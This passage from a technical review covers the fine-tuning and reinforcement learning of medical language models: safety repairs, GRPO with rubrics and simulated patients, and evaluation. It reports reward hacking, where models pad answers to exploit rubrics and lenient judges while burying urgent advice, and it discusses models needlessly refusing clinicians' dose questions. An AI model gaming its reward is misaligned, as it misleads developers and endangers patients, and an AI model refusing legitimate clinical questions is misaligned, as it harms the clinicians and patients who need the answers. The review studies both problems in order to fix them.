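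Adding a public safety dataset to medical training data, as developers without clinicians might do, can make a model less safe. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on MedQA and found that it gave harmful answers to 4.8% of harmful prompts. The rate rose to 31.1% when a tenth of the training data came from the public BeaverTails dataset.

An alternative is generative replay, in which the model writes its own safety examples. The original model writes risky questions and answers them, and a second model checks the answers. The developer replaces unsafe answers with safe ones and mixes the examples into the medical data at a ratio of one in ten. For Llama 3, harmful answers fell from 4.8% to 0.7% with no loss of exam accuracy. For Mistral, they fell from 41.0% to 13.1%, but exam accuracy dropped from 56.9% to 52.7%.

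For Llama 3, most of this benefit came from correcting the unsafe answers. When Fang and colleagues replayed the model's examples unedited, the harmful rate was 5.5%, no better than without replay. Deleting the unsafe examples lowered it only to 5.1%. More replay is not always better. In mathematics training, the harmful rate on one test rose again, from 0.9% to 8.1%, when the share of replayed data increased from a tenth to three tenths.

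Alssum and colleagues compared methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without forgetting. The best overall, dark experience replay, stores safety prompts together with the original model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. Training then reduces:

loss = loss on the new task + λ × squared difference between new and stored logits

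The second term keeps the model's reactions to dangerous prompts close to what they were, and λ sets how strongly. Learning without forgetting needs no stored prompts, because it keeps the model's internal activity on the new examples close to the original model's. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for safety.

Merging needs no safety data. Farn and colleagues took a simple weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models, choosing the weighting only by performance on the medical task. Averaging reduced the share of Llama's answers that were harmful from 30.1% to 0.3% on AdvBench and from 38.9% to 4.1% on the second test. With two more elaborate merging methods, about 24% of answers on the second test were still harmful. One was spherical interpolation, which the German team used after continued pretraining.

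| Repair | Model and training data | Harmful answers before and after repair | Task performance before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple merging | Llama 3, medical conversations | 30.1% → 0.3% | Similarity to doctors' replies: 0.571 → 0.574 |
| Generative replay | Llama 3, medical exam questions | 4.8% → 0.7% | Accuracy: 61.1% → 61.3% |
| Generative replay | Mistral, medical exam questions | 41.0% → 13.1% | Accuracy: 56.9% → 52.7% |
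| Dark experience replay | Llama 2, mathematics | 66.0% → 0.5% | Accuracy: 24.8% → 22.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | Llama 2, mathematics | 66.0% → 2.7% | Accuracy: 24.8% → 20.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Llama 2, mathematics | 66.0% → 44.8% | Accuracy: 24.8% → 23.8% |
| Merging by largest change | Llama 2, mathematics | 66.0% → 16.0% | Accuracy: 24.8% → 22.8% |

Readers can't use these rows to rank all the repairs, because the teams used different models and harmful prompts. In the mathematics experiments, Alssum and colleagues also did the original safety training themselves, on only 10,000 examples, and a commercial developer's safety training may be harder to erase. Similarity to doctors' replies is a weak measure of medical quality, particularly if many of those replies were unsafe. Even so, simple merging is a sensible first attempt, because it takes very little computation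 and a developer can try several weightings in a day. If the merged model still answers dangerous requests, the next step is to add corrected safety examples and fine-tune again.

### Refusing the doctor's question

An emergency doctor may need to know how much paracetamol causes liver damage, and how soon after an overdose the antidote stops working well. A model that refuses because the question mentions an overdose could delay treatment. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* how safety training causes such refusals. The model learns to refuse requests containing cues that appeared in harmful training requests, even when the cues themselves are harmless. A mention of a toxic dose could be one such cue.

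Alssum and colleagues tested for needless refusals with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They fine-tuned models on mathematics data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 1.3% of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 77% of the dangerous ones. Dark experience replay cut harmful answers to 2.3% but raised needless refusals to 14.4%. Learning without forgetting kept both rates low, at 2.7% and 3.0%, but its rate of harmful answers rose to 56% when 20% of the training data was harmful.

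None of those prompts came from clinicians. One of the tests includes a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and a model that answers it well may still refuse a question about toxic doses. *CARES*, a set of more than 18,000 medical prompts, is closer to what a developer needs because it covers harmless and malicious uses at four levels of harm.

A developer can also write pairs of requests that share alarming words. In one, a doctor treating a child asks for the toxic dose, and in the other, someone who has said they want to die asks for it. For the training data, the developer should write a full answer to the first and a response offering urgent help to the second, since a bare refusal would leave a person in danger without help. Many real questions fall between the two, and a model can't check whether the person typing is a doctor. A hospital tool restricted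 to staff can reasonably answer more of these questions than a public chatbot, so the developer should decide where the tool will run before setting an acceptable refusal rate.

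## Reinforcement learning with exam answers, rubrics and simulated patients

In Zhongjing's reinforcement learning, the score came from a reward model trained on doctors' rankings. Later developers have based the score on exam answer keys, rubrics and whole consultations with simulated patients. Exam answers are the easiest to check, while consultations are closest to what a doctor does.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

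In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each score counts only in comparison with the others. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Assistant*, used this formula to train a diagnostic model at the Chinese company Baidu:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers the person with the swollen lip four times, and the answers score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the tokens of the best answer more probable and those of the worst less probable, and the two average answers have no effect. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing, so questions that a model always or never gets right are of little use.

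Proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method used to train Zhongjing, needs a separate network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

where the ratio is the token's present probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2, there is nothing more to gain from a token in the best answer once it has become 20% more probable. Baichuan raised the upper limit for its 32-billion-parameter medical model, described in *Baichuan-M2* (2025), so that the model would keep trying unusual answers for longer.

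Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the answers score nearly the same. Rewards of 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61 give the same advantages as in the example above, although a difference of 0.01 may be only scoring noise. Baichuan left out the division and only subtracted the mean.

As in reinforcement learning with a reward model, many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

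penalty = β × average of ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The average runs over the tokens the trained model writes, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero at first and grows as the two models diverge. It helps preserve fluent language and earlier training, including refusals, and makes flaws in the score harder to exploit, but it also holds back real improvement. Baichuan dropped it for M2 because it limited how far the reward could rise and required running the starting model alongside the new one. A developer who does the same should repeat the tests of refusals and general skills afterwards.

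### Exam answers

An exam question has an answer key, so a short program can give 1 for the right letter and 0 for anything else. This check takes almost no compute, and fluent wording can't raise the score. HuatuoGPT-o1 and Med-RLVR learned from exam questions with known answers.

But the score depends only on the final answer. A model may wrongly write that lip swelling from an ACE inhibitor is an ordinary allergy, choose "stop the drug" anyway and receive the full reward. With five options, a random guess is correct a fifth of the time. The question also names the drug, so the model gets no practice in asking which drugs a patient takes.

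Baichuan began M2's reinforcement learning with questions of this kind, mixed with mathematics and programming. It kept only those that required reasoning and had one definite answer that advanced language models could confirm. It also matched their difficulty to the fine-tuned model's ability. Afterwards M2 was clearly better at diagnosis and treatment planning in complex cases, but gained less on questions of medical knowledge. This fits the method, because a reward can strengthen reasoning that the model already produces some of the time but can't supply a fact it never learned.

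*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gets checkable answers from guidelines instead of exams by turning their recommendations into small computer programs. Each program takes facts about a patient, such as age and kidney function, and returns what the guideline recommends, so it can label any number of invented patients without a doctor or a judge model. Fine-tuning and GRPO on questions labelled this way raised Qwen3.5-9B from 73.2% to 80.1% on MedQA exam questions and from 32.7% to 41.4% on a harder set of diagnostic cases. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored 71.1% on MedQA, close to the Qwen model before this training, but only 19.3% on the diagnostic cases. Its older base model may explain part of the gap on the cases.

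Shen and colleagues also tried rewarding a step of the reasoning. Suppose a rule is to send people with a swollen lip to hospital if they take an ACE inhibitor. The model is told that a patient with a swollen lip went to hospital, but not which drugs the patient takes. It must give the rule's recommendation for the same patient with a normal lip, and it gets the reward only if it also works out that the patient takes an ACE inhibitor. This stricter reward did not produce the best model. The final version's fine-tuning data included such what-if questions, but its GRPO stage used ordinary questions and checked only the final answer.

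### Rubrics for open answers

Most questions from patients have no single right answer. For these, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, turn these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met − sum of all negative weights) / sum of all weights, ignoring their signs

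Weights run from −10 to +10, and a negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. For the swollen lip, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which medicines the person takes | +10 | Yes | No |
| Says which symptoms mean calling an ambulance | +6 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the person to treat the swelling at home and wait | −10 | No | Yes |

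The absolute values of the weights add up to 30. Answer A scores (10 + 4 + 10) / 30, or 0.80. Answer B scores (6 + 4 − 10 + 10) / 30, or 0.33. A blank answer would also score 0.33, because it avoids the bad advice. Those free points do no harm in GRPO, because every answer to the question starts with them and subtracting the mean removes them. The choice of criteria matters much more, since B would beat A if the rubric had only the two middle rows.

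Doctors can't write a rubric for every training question, so Baichuan trained a model to write them for M2. Medical experts first chose the main dimensions to grade, such as diagnostic accuracy, empathy and the logic of the questioning. A language model proposed criteria, and the experts picked the ones that suited each case and weighted them. Language models then expanded this collection, and Baichuan trained a smaller rubric generator on the expanded set.

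On 100 test cases, the generator's criteria agreed with the experts' 92.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged agreement by a loose standard, counting two criteria as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension. "Asks about blood pressure medicines" and "asks about food allergies" might pass as a match, since both concern history-taking. A matching dimension also doesn't show that the weights are right.

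The judge model can misread a rubric too. When Baichuan asked it whether an answer conformed to a negative criterion, which describes bad behaviour, it often judged whether the answer was good instead of whether the behaviour was present. The company wrote separate instructions for positive and negative criteria to fix this.

Rubrics also made M2 wordy, because an answer that mentions everything meets more criteria. Baichuan added a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length, so a 400-token answer gets 0.2 and a 1,600-token answer gets 0.1. Only high-scoring answers could receive the bonus, and only once the group scored well enough, so that a very short, poor answer could not benefit. Answers became shorter while quality on a sample of HealthBench kept rising. Models also exploit rubrics in ways that are harder to see than length.

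### Patients who withhold facts

A rubric can reward a model for asking a single question about medicines, but to learn what to do with the reply, the model has to receive one. Over millions of training turns, those replies have to come from a simulated patient.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) includes the script for a case much like the swollen lip. The patient, Wendi, is 33 and has tense, swollen lips. She started lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, two weeks earlier. Asked about medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill". She names it only if the doctor asks which one it is, not in response to a general question such as whether there is anything else the doctor should know.

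Wendi has to withhold the right amount of information. If she listed her medicines in her opening message, the model could reach the diagnosis without asking anything, and training would reward that. If she hid the drug too well, none of the attempts in a group would uncover it, and there would be no better attempt for GRPO to reinforce.

Baichuan based M2's simulated patients on medical records with identifying details removed, and gave each a personality and a social background. An extrovert asks about treatments without prompting, and a patient who is short of money often resists expensive ones. Training needs so many conversations that using a large model to play the patients was too expensive. Small models revealed facts nobody had asked about, contradicted the patients' records, and ended conversations too early or not at all. Baichuan therefore split the job among three components.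 The first decides whether the consultation is over, for example because the doctor has given a diagnosis. The second writes the patient's replies in character, and the third checks them against the record.

When Baichuan gave psychological descriptions to a patient played by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, the patient leaked more information and strayed further from the record. Baichuan says its own simulator strikes a better balance between showing a personality and avoiding these errors. For M3, the company still found patients who take the initiative too unstable for long training, so it switched to passive ones who wait for questions. But a quarter of M3's training consultations begin partway through, just after the patient has interrupted with a question, often an anxious one about how serious the illness is. Baichuan hides the earlier part from the simulator, which might otherwise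 copy the talkative style.

### Which turn made the difference

Suppose a model asks Wendi 20 questions. One uncovers the lisinopril, five repeat earlier questions about itching, and the model's diagnosis is right. Plain GRPO gives the whole consultation one reward, so the repeated questions become more likely along with the useful one. This should even out over enough consultations, since repetition also occurs in consultations that go badly, but that takes a lot of data.

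Guo and colleagues score every turn separately. A judge model compares the reply, and the six written reasoning steps before it, with a reference reply for the same point in the conversation. It also deducts points for diagnoses and findings that don't appear in the guideline material behind the case. The feedback is immediate, but a good question may lose marks because it differs from the reference. The model being trained also practises on prepared conversations, so its mistakes in one turn don't affect later turns.

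M2 talked to simulated patients, but Baichuan split the conversations into fragments. After each exchange, the rubric generator wrote criteria for that moment, and the judge scored the model's next reply against them. Baichuan discarded fragments in which the patient repeated itself or began to act as the doctor. Scoring fragments is stable and takes fairly little compute, but a question that proves useful ten turns later gets credit only if the rubric already covers it.

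M2 scored 34.7 on the hardest part of HealthBench. At the time, the only other model above 32 was GPT-5, at 46.2. M2 also scored highest on asking for missing context among the models Baichuan compared. These results are impressive for a model of its size, but HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, much as M2's training did, and its scores can't establish whether M2 questions real patients well.

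### Baichuan-M3's stages and step penalties

M3, which has 235 billion parameters, learned to conduct consultations in four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and giving a final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and the model receives everything from the earlier stages plus an instruction for the next one.

Between stages, Baichuan discards any output that scores below a threshold, so the model never practises choosing tests from a history that missed the lisinopril. This keeps errors from spreading through the training data, but as a result M3 probably gets little practice at noticing a bad history and going back to ask again, which it would need to do in use.

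To deal with faults inside a conversation, Baichuan added step penalties. A checking model looks at each exchange for problems such as repetition or a safety risk and assigns it a factor, γ. A clean exchange has a γ of 1. Repetition gets about 0.1, and stiff phrasing about 0.9. If an exchange has several faults, only the most serious counts. The advantage of each turn is then

advantage = (γ × overall reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

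The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards before any penalties. Suppose a consultation earns 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A turn with no penalty gets (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.1, or +1.0. If a turn repeats a question, the penalty reduces its reward to 0.08, so it gets (0.08 − 0.7) / 0.1, or −6.2. The model learns to avoid the repetition while keeping the rest of a good consultation.

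A stiffly phrased turn in the same consultation gets (0.72 − 0.7) / 0.1, or +0.2, so training still slightly encourages it. Once the model has improved and all its consultations score close to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same turn gets (0.72 − 0.8) / 0.02, or −4, and training discourages it. Training therefore corrects serious faults first and style later, without a preset schedule.

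Baichuan compared this method with two simpler ones. GRPO with a single overall reward steadily raised the rubric score, but the model repeated itself more. Subtracting a repetition penalty from the whole consultation's reward stopped the repetition, but the questions no longer followed logically from one another. Step penalties reduced repetition and kept the questions logically connected, as judged by GPT-5 on a three-point scale.

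The penalties identify turns that break a rule, but they don't distinguish useful turns from harmless ones. The question that uncovered the lisinopril gets the same +1.0 as a polite remark about the weather, as long as the remark breaks no rule.

Baichuan did not train all of M3's skills together, because improvement in one can damage another. It trained separate specialists for consultations, health advice and general abilities, then used them as teachers for a single student model. This is different from merging by averaging parameters, as the Aloe developers did. First the specialists wrote answers, and the student learned from them with a modified loss:

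loss = −ln p(token), if the student gives the token a lower probability than the teacher does; otherwise 0

The ordinary next-token loss would keep raising the probability of a sampled answer even after the student matched its teacher. The modified loss stops at that point, which leaves some probability for other answers. Training with the modified loss scored 38.5 on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 33.2 for the ordinary loss, and the two scored about the same on ScanBench, Baichuan's own test of consultations. Afterwards, the student wrote its own answers and learned from the task rewards and the teachers together. The rewards for health advice included a separate check of factual claims.

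### ResidencyRL: a general model and 57,000 cases

Google's ResidencyRL, published in August 2026, scores the consultation as a whole. Liévin and colleagues started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, without medical continued pretraining. They generated about 57,000 cases covering 81 common reasons for seeking care, from coughs to prescription refills. Most were ordinary online consultations. About 5,000 contained a hidden decisive fact, as Wendi's case does, and 2,583 were safety cases with difficult patients, who might play down a heart attack or refuse to go to hospital.

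A consultation can run to 60 messages. The model also uses software tools to submit its diagnosis, urgency rating, treatment plan and notes. Afterwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores everything against the facts of the case in eight separate calls, each limited to one group of criteria. The main reward runs from 0 to 3:

reward = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style)

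Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The model loses 2 points for inventing a symptom and 3 for recommending something dangerous for that patient. In the safety cases, it also loses 3 points for missing a red flag or setting the urgency too low, and 2 for leaving out a critical question. From 30 turns on, it loses points for length, because without this penalty it went through every symptom it could. The total deduction cannot exceed 3 points.

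Under this scoring, history-taking is worth at most a third of a point directly, although a poor history can also spoil the diagnosis and the plan. Missing a red flag cancels a perfect score, but that penalty applies only in the safety cases, which made up about 2% of the training mix. Because of the cap, a model that has already made one 3-point mistake receives no further penalty for another.

The published conversation with Wendi shows another effect of the reward. The model asks about blood pressure medicines, gets the name, files the case as an emergency and recommends stopping lisinopril immediately. But it tells Wendi only that a clinician will be with her shortly, probably because the reward deducts 2 points for revealing the plan meant for clinicians. This is reasonable in a clinic where a clinician is about to join, but in a public chatbot the same reward would train the model to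 withhold urgent advice that the patient needs.

Liévin and colleagues tested the model before and after training on 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new safety cases:

| Measure | Ordinary cases | Difficult patients |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (at least 4 out of 5) | 86.4% → 88.4% | 81.0% → 88.0% |
| Medicines and past history, out of 5 | 3.00 → 3.58 | 2.63 → 3.43 |
| Social and lifestyle history, out of 5 | 1.31 → 2.64 | 1.57 → 2.67 |
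| Missed a critical question | Not scored | 65.5% → 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | Not scored | 45.5% → 31.5% |
| Dangerous recommendation | Not scored | 21.5% → 16.5% |
| Urgency set too low | Not scored | 4.0% → 4.5% |

Missed red flags fell by 31% in relative terms, which is a real improvement, but the trained model still missed a red flag in nearly a third of these cases. The fall in dangerous recommendations could be chance, and urgency did not improve on this measure. The test used the same scoring as training, and Liévin and colleagues accept that these figures mainly show that the model learned to do well on its reward. They rely on other tests for their main evidence.

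The results on outside tests are more modest. On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, another test with simulated patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% and from 53.5% to 60.0%, but neither gain was significant. CRAFT-MD presents the same cases in different formats. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.5% when the model was given the full case description, and from 58.1% to 62.8% when it had to question a patient first. Training therefore narrowed the gap between the two formats only slightly, from about 23 percentage points to about 22. Some of the improvement seems to have come from better use of the facts, since accuracy also rose when the model did not have to collect them.

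The best evidence comes from board-certified doctors who compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model produced which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of pairs. Other clinicians had designed the cases, and both models ran inside software that Google had already tuned for the original model. The preference was strongest for completeness of questioning, at 90.7%. On the safety of the treatment plan, the doctors preferred the trained model in 42.3% of pairs and the original in 3.1%, and rated the rest as ties. However, the patients were simulated, and a doctor reading a transcript may like thoroughness more than a frightened patient typing answers does.

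In one published case that bears directly on that question, the patient describes a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can come before a stroke. The original model advised emergency care almost at once, then invented a medical history for its notes. The trained model took ten turns to collect the real history before giving that advice. Liévin and colleagues say this caused no meaningful delay, but it would be safer to give the emergency advice first and ask the remaining questions while help is on the way.

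Liévin and colleagues tested whether good examples in the prompt could replace reinforcement learning by giving the original model five of the best consultations from training. Its history-taking score rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 after reinforcement learning, and its consultations were longer. Five consultations from the untrained model made it worse. The examples didn't match reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on thousands of the high-scoring consultations would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the hidden facts, the difficult patients and the penalties.

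The training covered only text, single visits and English-speaking patients in the United States. The model could order a blood test but never saw the result. It was also tested separately on cancer cases, which it had not trained on. Specialists found that it often asked several questions in one turn, which could overwhelm a patient who has just learned they have cancer.

### Simulated patients and real ones

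Clinicians judged 99 of 100 consultations in the Google study to be realistic, but a realistic simulation is still a weaker test than a real patient. Wendi, a simulated patient, states exactly which pill she takes and when she started it as soon as she is asked the right question. A real person may have thrown the box away, or may confuse two tablets, stop replying halfway through or send a photograph of the lip.

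The disclosure rules can also teach a model to question patients in a way that works better on the simulator than on people. Wendi never reveals the drug in reply to a general question, so cases like hers reward a model for working through specific questions. Many real patients would mention a new pill if a doctor asked what had changed lately and then let them talk. Google's communication score includes some credit for open questions, but that credit is a small part of the total.

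Using models from the same family adds further risks. In ResidencyRL, Gemini 3.5 Flash is both the model in training and the simulated patient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and checks the cases and scores the consultations. As in AMIE's self-play, a factual error that the models share could go unnoticed, and here the judge might also reward it. The trained model may also pick up hints more easily from a patient played by a closely related model than from one played by an unrelated model, and the judge may prefer a style like its own.

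The judge scored the trained model too highly. In the 12 of the 97 comparisons where clinicians had no preference or chose the original, it gave the trained model a median lead of 0.31 points out of 5. Where clinicians preferred the trained model, the lead was 0.61. The judge's scores therefore distinguished larger improvements from smaller ones, but a small lead didn't mean that doctors would see any improvement. Liévin and colleagues attribute the bias to training against similar scores. Their data don't separate out the effect of the shared model family.

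Using a judge model from another company helps, though models trained on much the same web text can share mistakes. It is safer to have clinicians write some of the test cases and answers, keep those out of training, and have actors play the patients. The actors should know the facts of the case but not the simulator's rules for releasing them. If a model finds the lisinopril with the simulator but misses it with the actors, it has learned those rules, and more training with the same simulated patients is unlikely to help.

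## When the training score rises and the answers get worse

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score the developer has chosen, and the model can often do this without giving better advice. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a medical model can score higher with a long answer full of minor points than with a short one that contains the advice the patient needs.

Suppose the person with the swollen lip mentions the new blood pressure pill in the first message, so the model doesn't have to ask about it. A rubric might score two answers like this:

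| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get urgent medical care | +10 | No | Yes |
| Explains that the pill can cause the swelling | +5 | Yes | No |
| Says that antihistamines may not help | +3 | Yes | No |
| Asks about earlier swelling | +3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests noting when the swelling began | +2 | Yes | No |
| Tells the person to keep taking the pill | −8 | No | No |

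The absolute values of the weights add up to 31. Baichuan's reward formula gives both answers 8 points for avoiding the dangerous suggestion. Answer A scores (5 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 8) / 31, or 0.68. Answer B scores (10 + 8) / 31, or 0.58. GRPO would therefore favour A, which is more informative but leaves someone at home whose airway may be closing.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same pattern in real training runs. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts and rubrics. They then measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage was the ordinary score, which uses criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness was the score on consensus criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an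 emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have reported an improvement.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that message, one of which was to avoid a wordy or unclear referral. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When the researchers repeated the training, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps.

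The size of the fall depends on the judge model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, scored the trained model 28 points lower than the original, but a judge from the same family as the training judge scored it only 8 points lower. The fall itself is more certain than its size. GPT-5.6-luna also scored the trained model far lower, and when these two outside judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the original model in 66% of the pairs it could decide and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

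The researchers could see the faulty incentive before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

### Testing the possible causes

The researchers changed one part of the training at a time, usually with three runs of each version:

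| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, heavier weights on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the starting model | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
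| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups plus an appropriateness criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause. Tripling the weight of critical criteria would reverse the order of answers A and B, but it did not help either, because a model can include the referral and still earn points for everything else it adds. The strong drift penalty preserved appropriateness mostly by preventing the model from learning much.

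Fine-tuning the same base model on example answers released with RubricHub raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data did not cause the worse answers. The fine-tuned model also matched the best grouped version on HealthBench, though its accuracy on MedQA exam questions fell by 5.7 points. Each example answer was the best of six by rubric score. Using a rubric to select good examples may therefore be safer than training a model to maximise the rubric score. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the model being trained did not write the examples.

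Changing how the judge's verdicts are combined helped more. In the grouped versions, an answer earns a group's weight only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. In the swollen-lip example, the referral (+10) and the dangerous suggestion (−8) could form one group worth 18, and the other four criteria could form another worth 13. Answer A fails the first group and passes the second, so it scores 13/31, or 0.42. Answer B, which includes the referral, does the opposite and now scores higher, at 18/31, or 0.58.

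The full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups and rewrite them. Each group also gets a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model.

One reason is that the groups' scores are still added together. In the researchers' example, a person has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The group for recognising an emergency is worth 59 points, possible causes 118, expected tests 36 and clear communication 20. An answer that failed only the emergency group would score 174/233, or 0.75, while one that passed only that group would score 0.25.

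A developer could give no reward to any answer that fails the emergency group. But if the model rarely passed it, most answers would score zero, and GRPO would often have no differences in reward to learn from. Similarly, when the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

A rubric also depends on a judge that applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with RubricHub rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the judges' verdicts. On answers Qwen2.5-7B gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with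 the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. By the end of the weak judge's run, most of the apparent new progress came from the judge's mistakes. Training makes answers that exploit a judge's errors more common, so a judge that is wrong on one criterion in six can cause problems in training even if it seems good enough for testing.

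HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria, from medicine and science, into three kinds of error:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require the answer to recommend urgent care and explain why, and the judge gives credit without the explanation.
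- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. An answer might say that lip swelling can affect breathing, and the judge counts this as advice to go to hospital.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting "see your doctor this week" as urgent care.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The first kind of error is also a risk when criteria are grouped, because the judge has to check several requirements before giving one verdict. A developer could have the judge assess each criterion separately and use a program to compute whether the group passes.

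The team also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no judge. The model first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The team then calculates how probable the same model finds those answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [ln p(answer, given the question) − ln p(answer, given the question and rubric)]

If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as though it could see the rubric. A developer can stop training when the gap stops shrinking. In medical training with the weak judge, the gap was closest to zero at the checkpoint with the panel's highest score for two of three model sizes. For the third, it was closest to zero 75 steps before the panel's score peaked. Judged by the training score, the best place to stop would have been the end of each run.

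However, both the gap and the panel's score are meaningful only if the rubric is right, and using a better judge did not fix the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained model about 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

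### Missing criteria or faulty addition

The two studies disagree about what is wrong with the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or the absence of unwanted content. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

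*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the worse answers to adding separate scores together. Its strongest evidence is that grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. If missing criteria were the only problem, grouping the existing ones should not have helped that much.

The results in the table support both explanations. Grouping the unchanged criteria gained 8.9 points over the ordinary sum. Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum gained 8.2 points. That criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Combining it with rewritten groups gained 17.1 points. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it rewards nearly the same thing the test measures, but the gain from adding it still shows that what a rubric omits matters.

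Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on the cause is weaker. They ran each setup only once and observed that presence criteria, length and false claims rose together, but they did not change the rubric to test its effect. Neither explanation accounts for the whole loss, since even the combined repair left the model 11 points below where it started. Both studies also relied on model judges rather than new ratings by doctors.

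### Rewarding only necessary and correct sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to discourage unwanted content without listing every kind of it. Their reward, called FORK, combines two measures. Recall is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the answer meets. Precision is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. In its simplest form, the reward is their harmonic mean:

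reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

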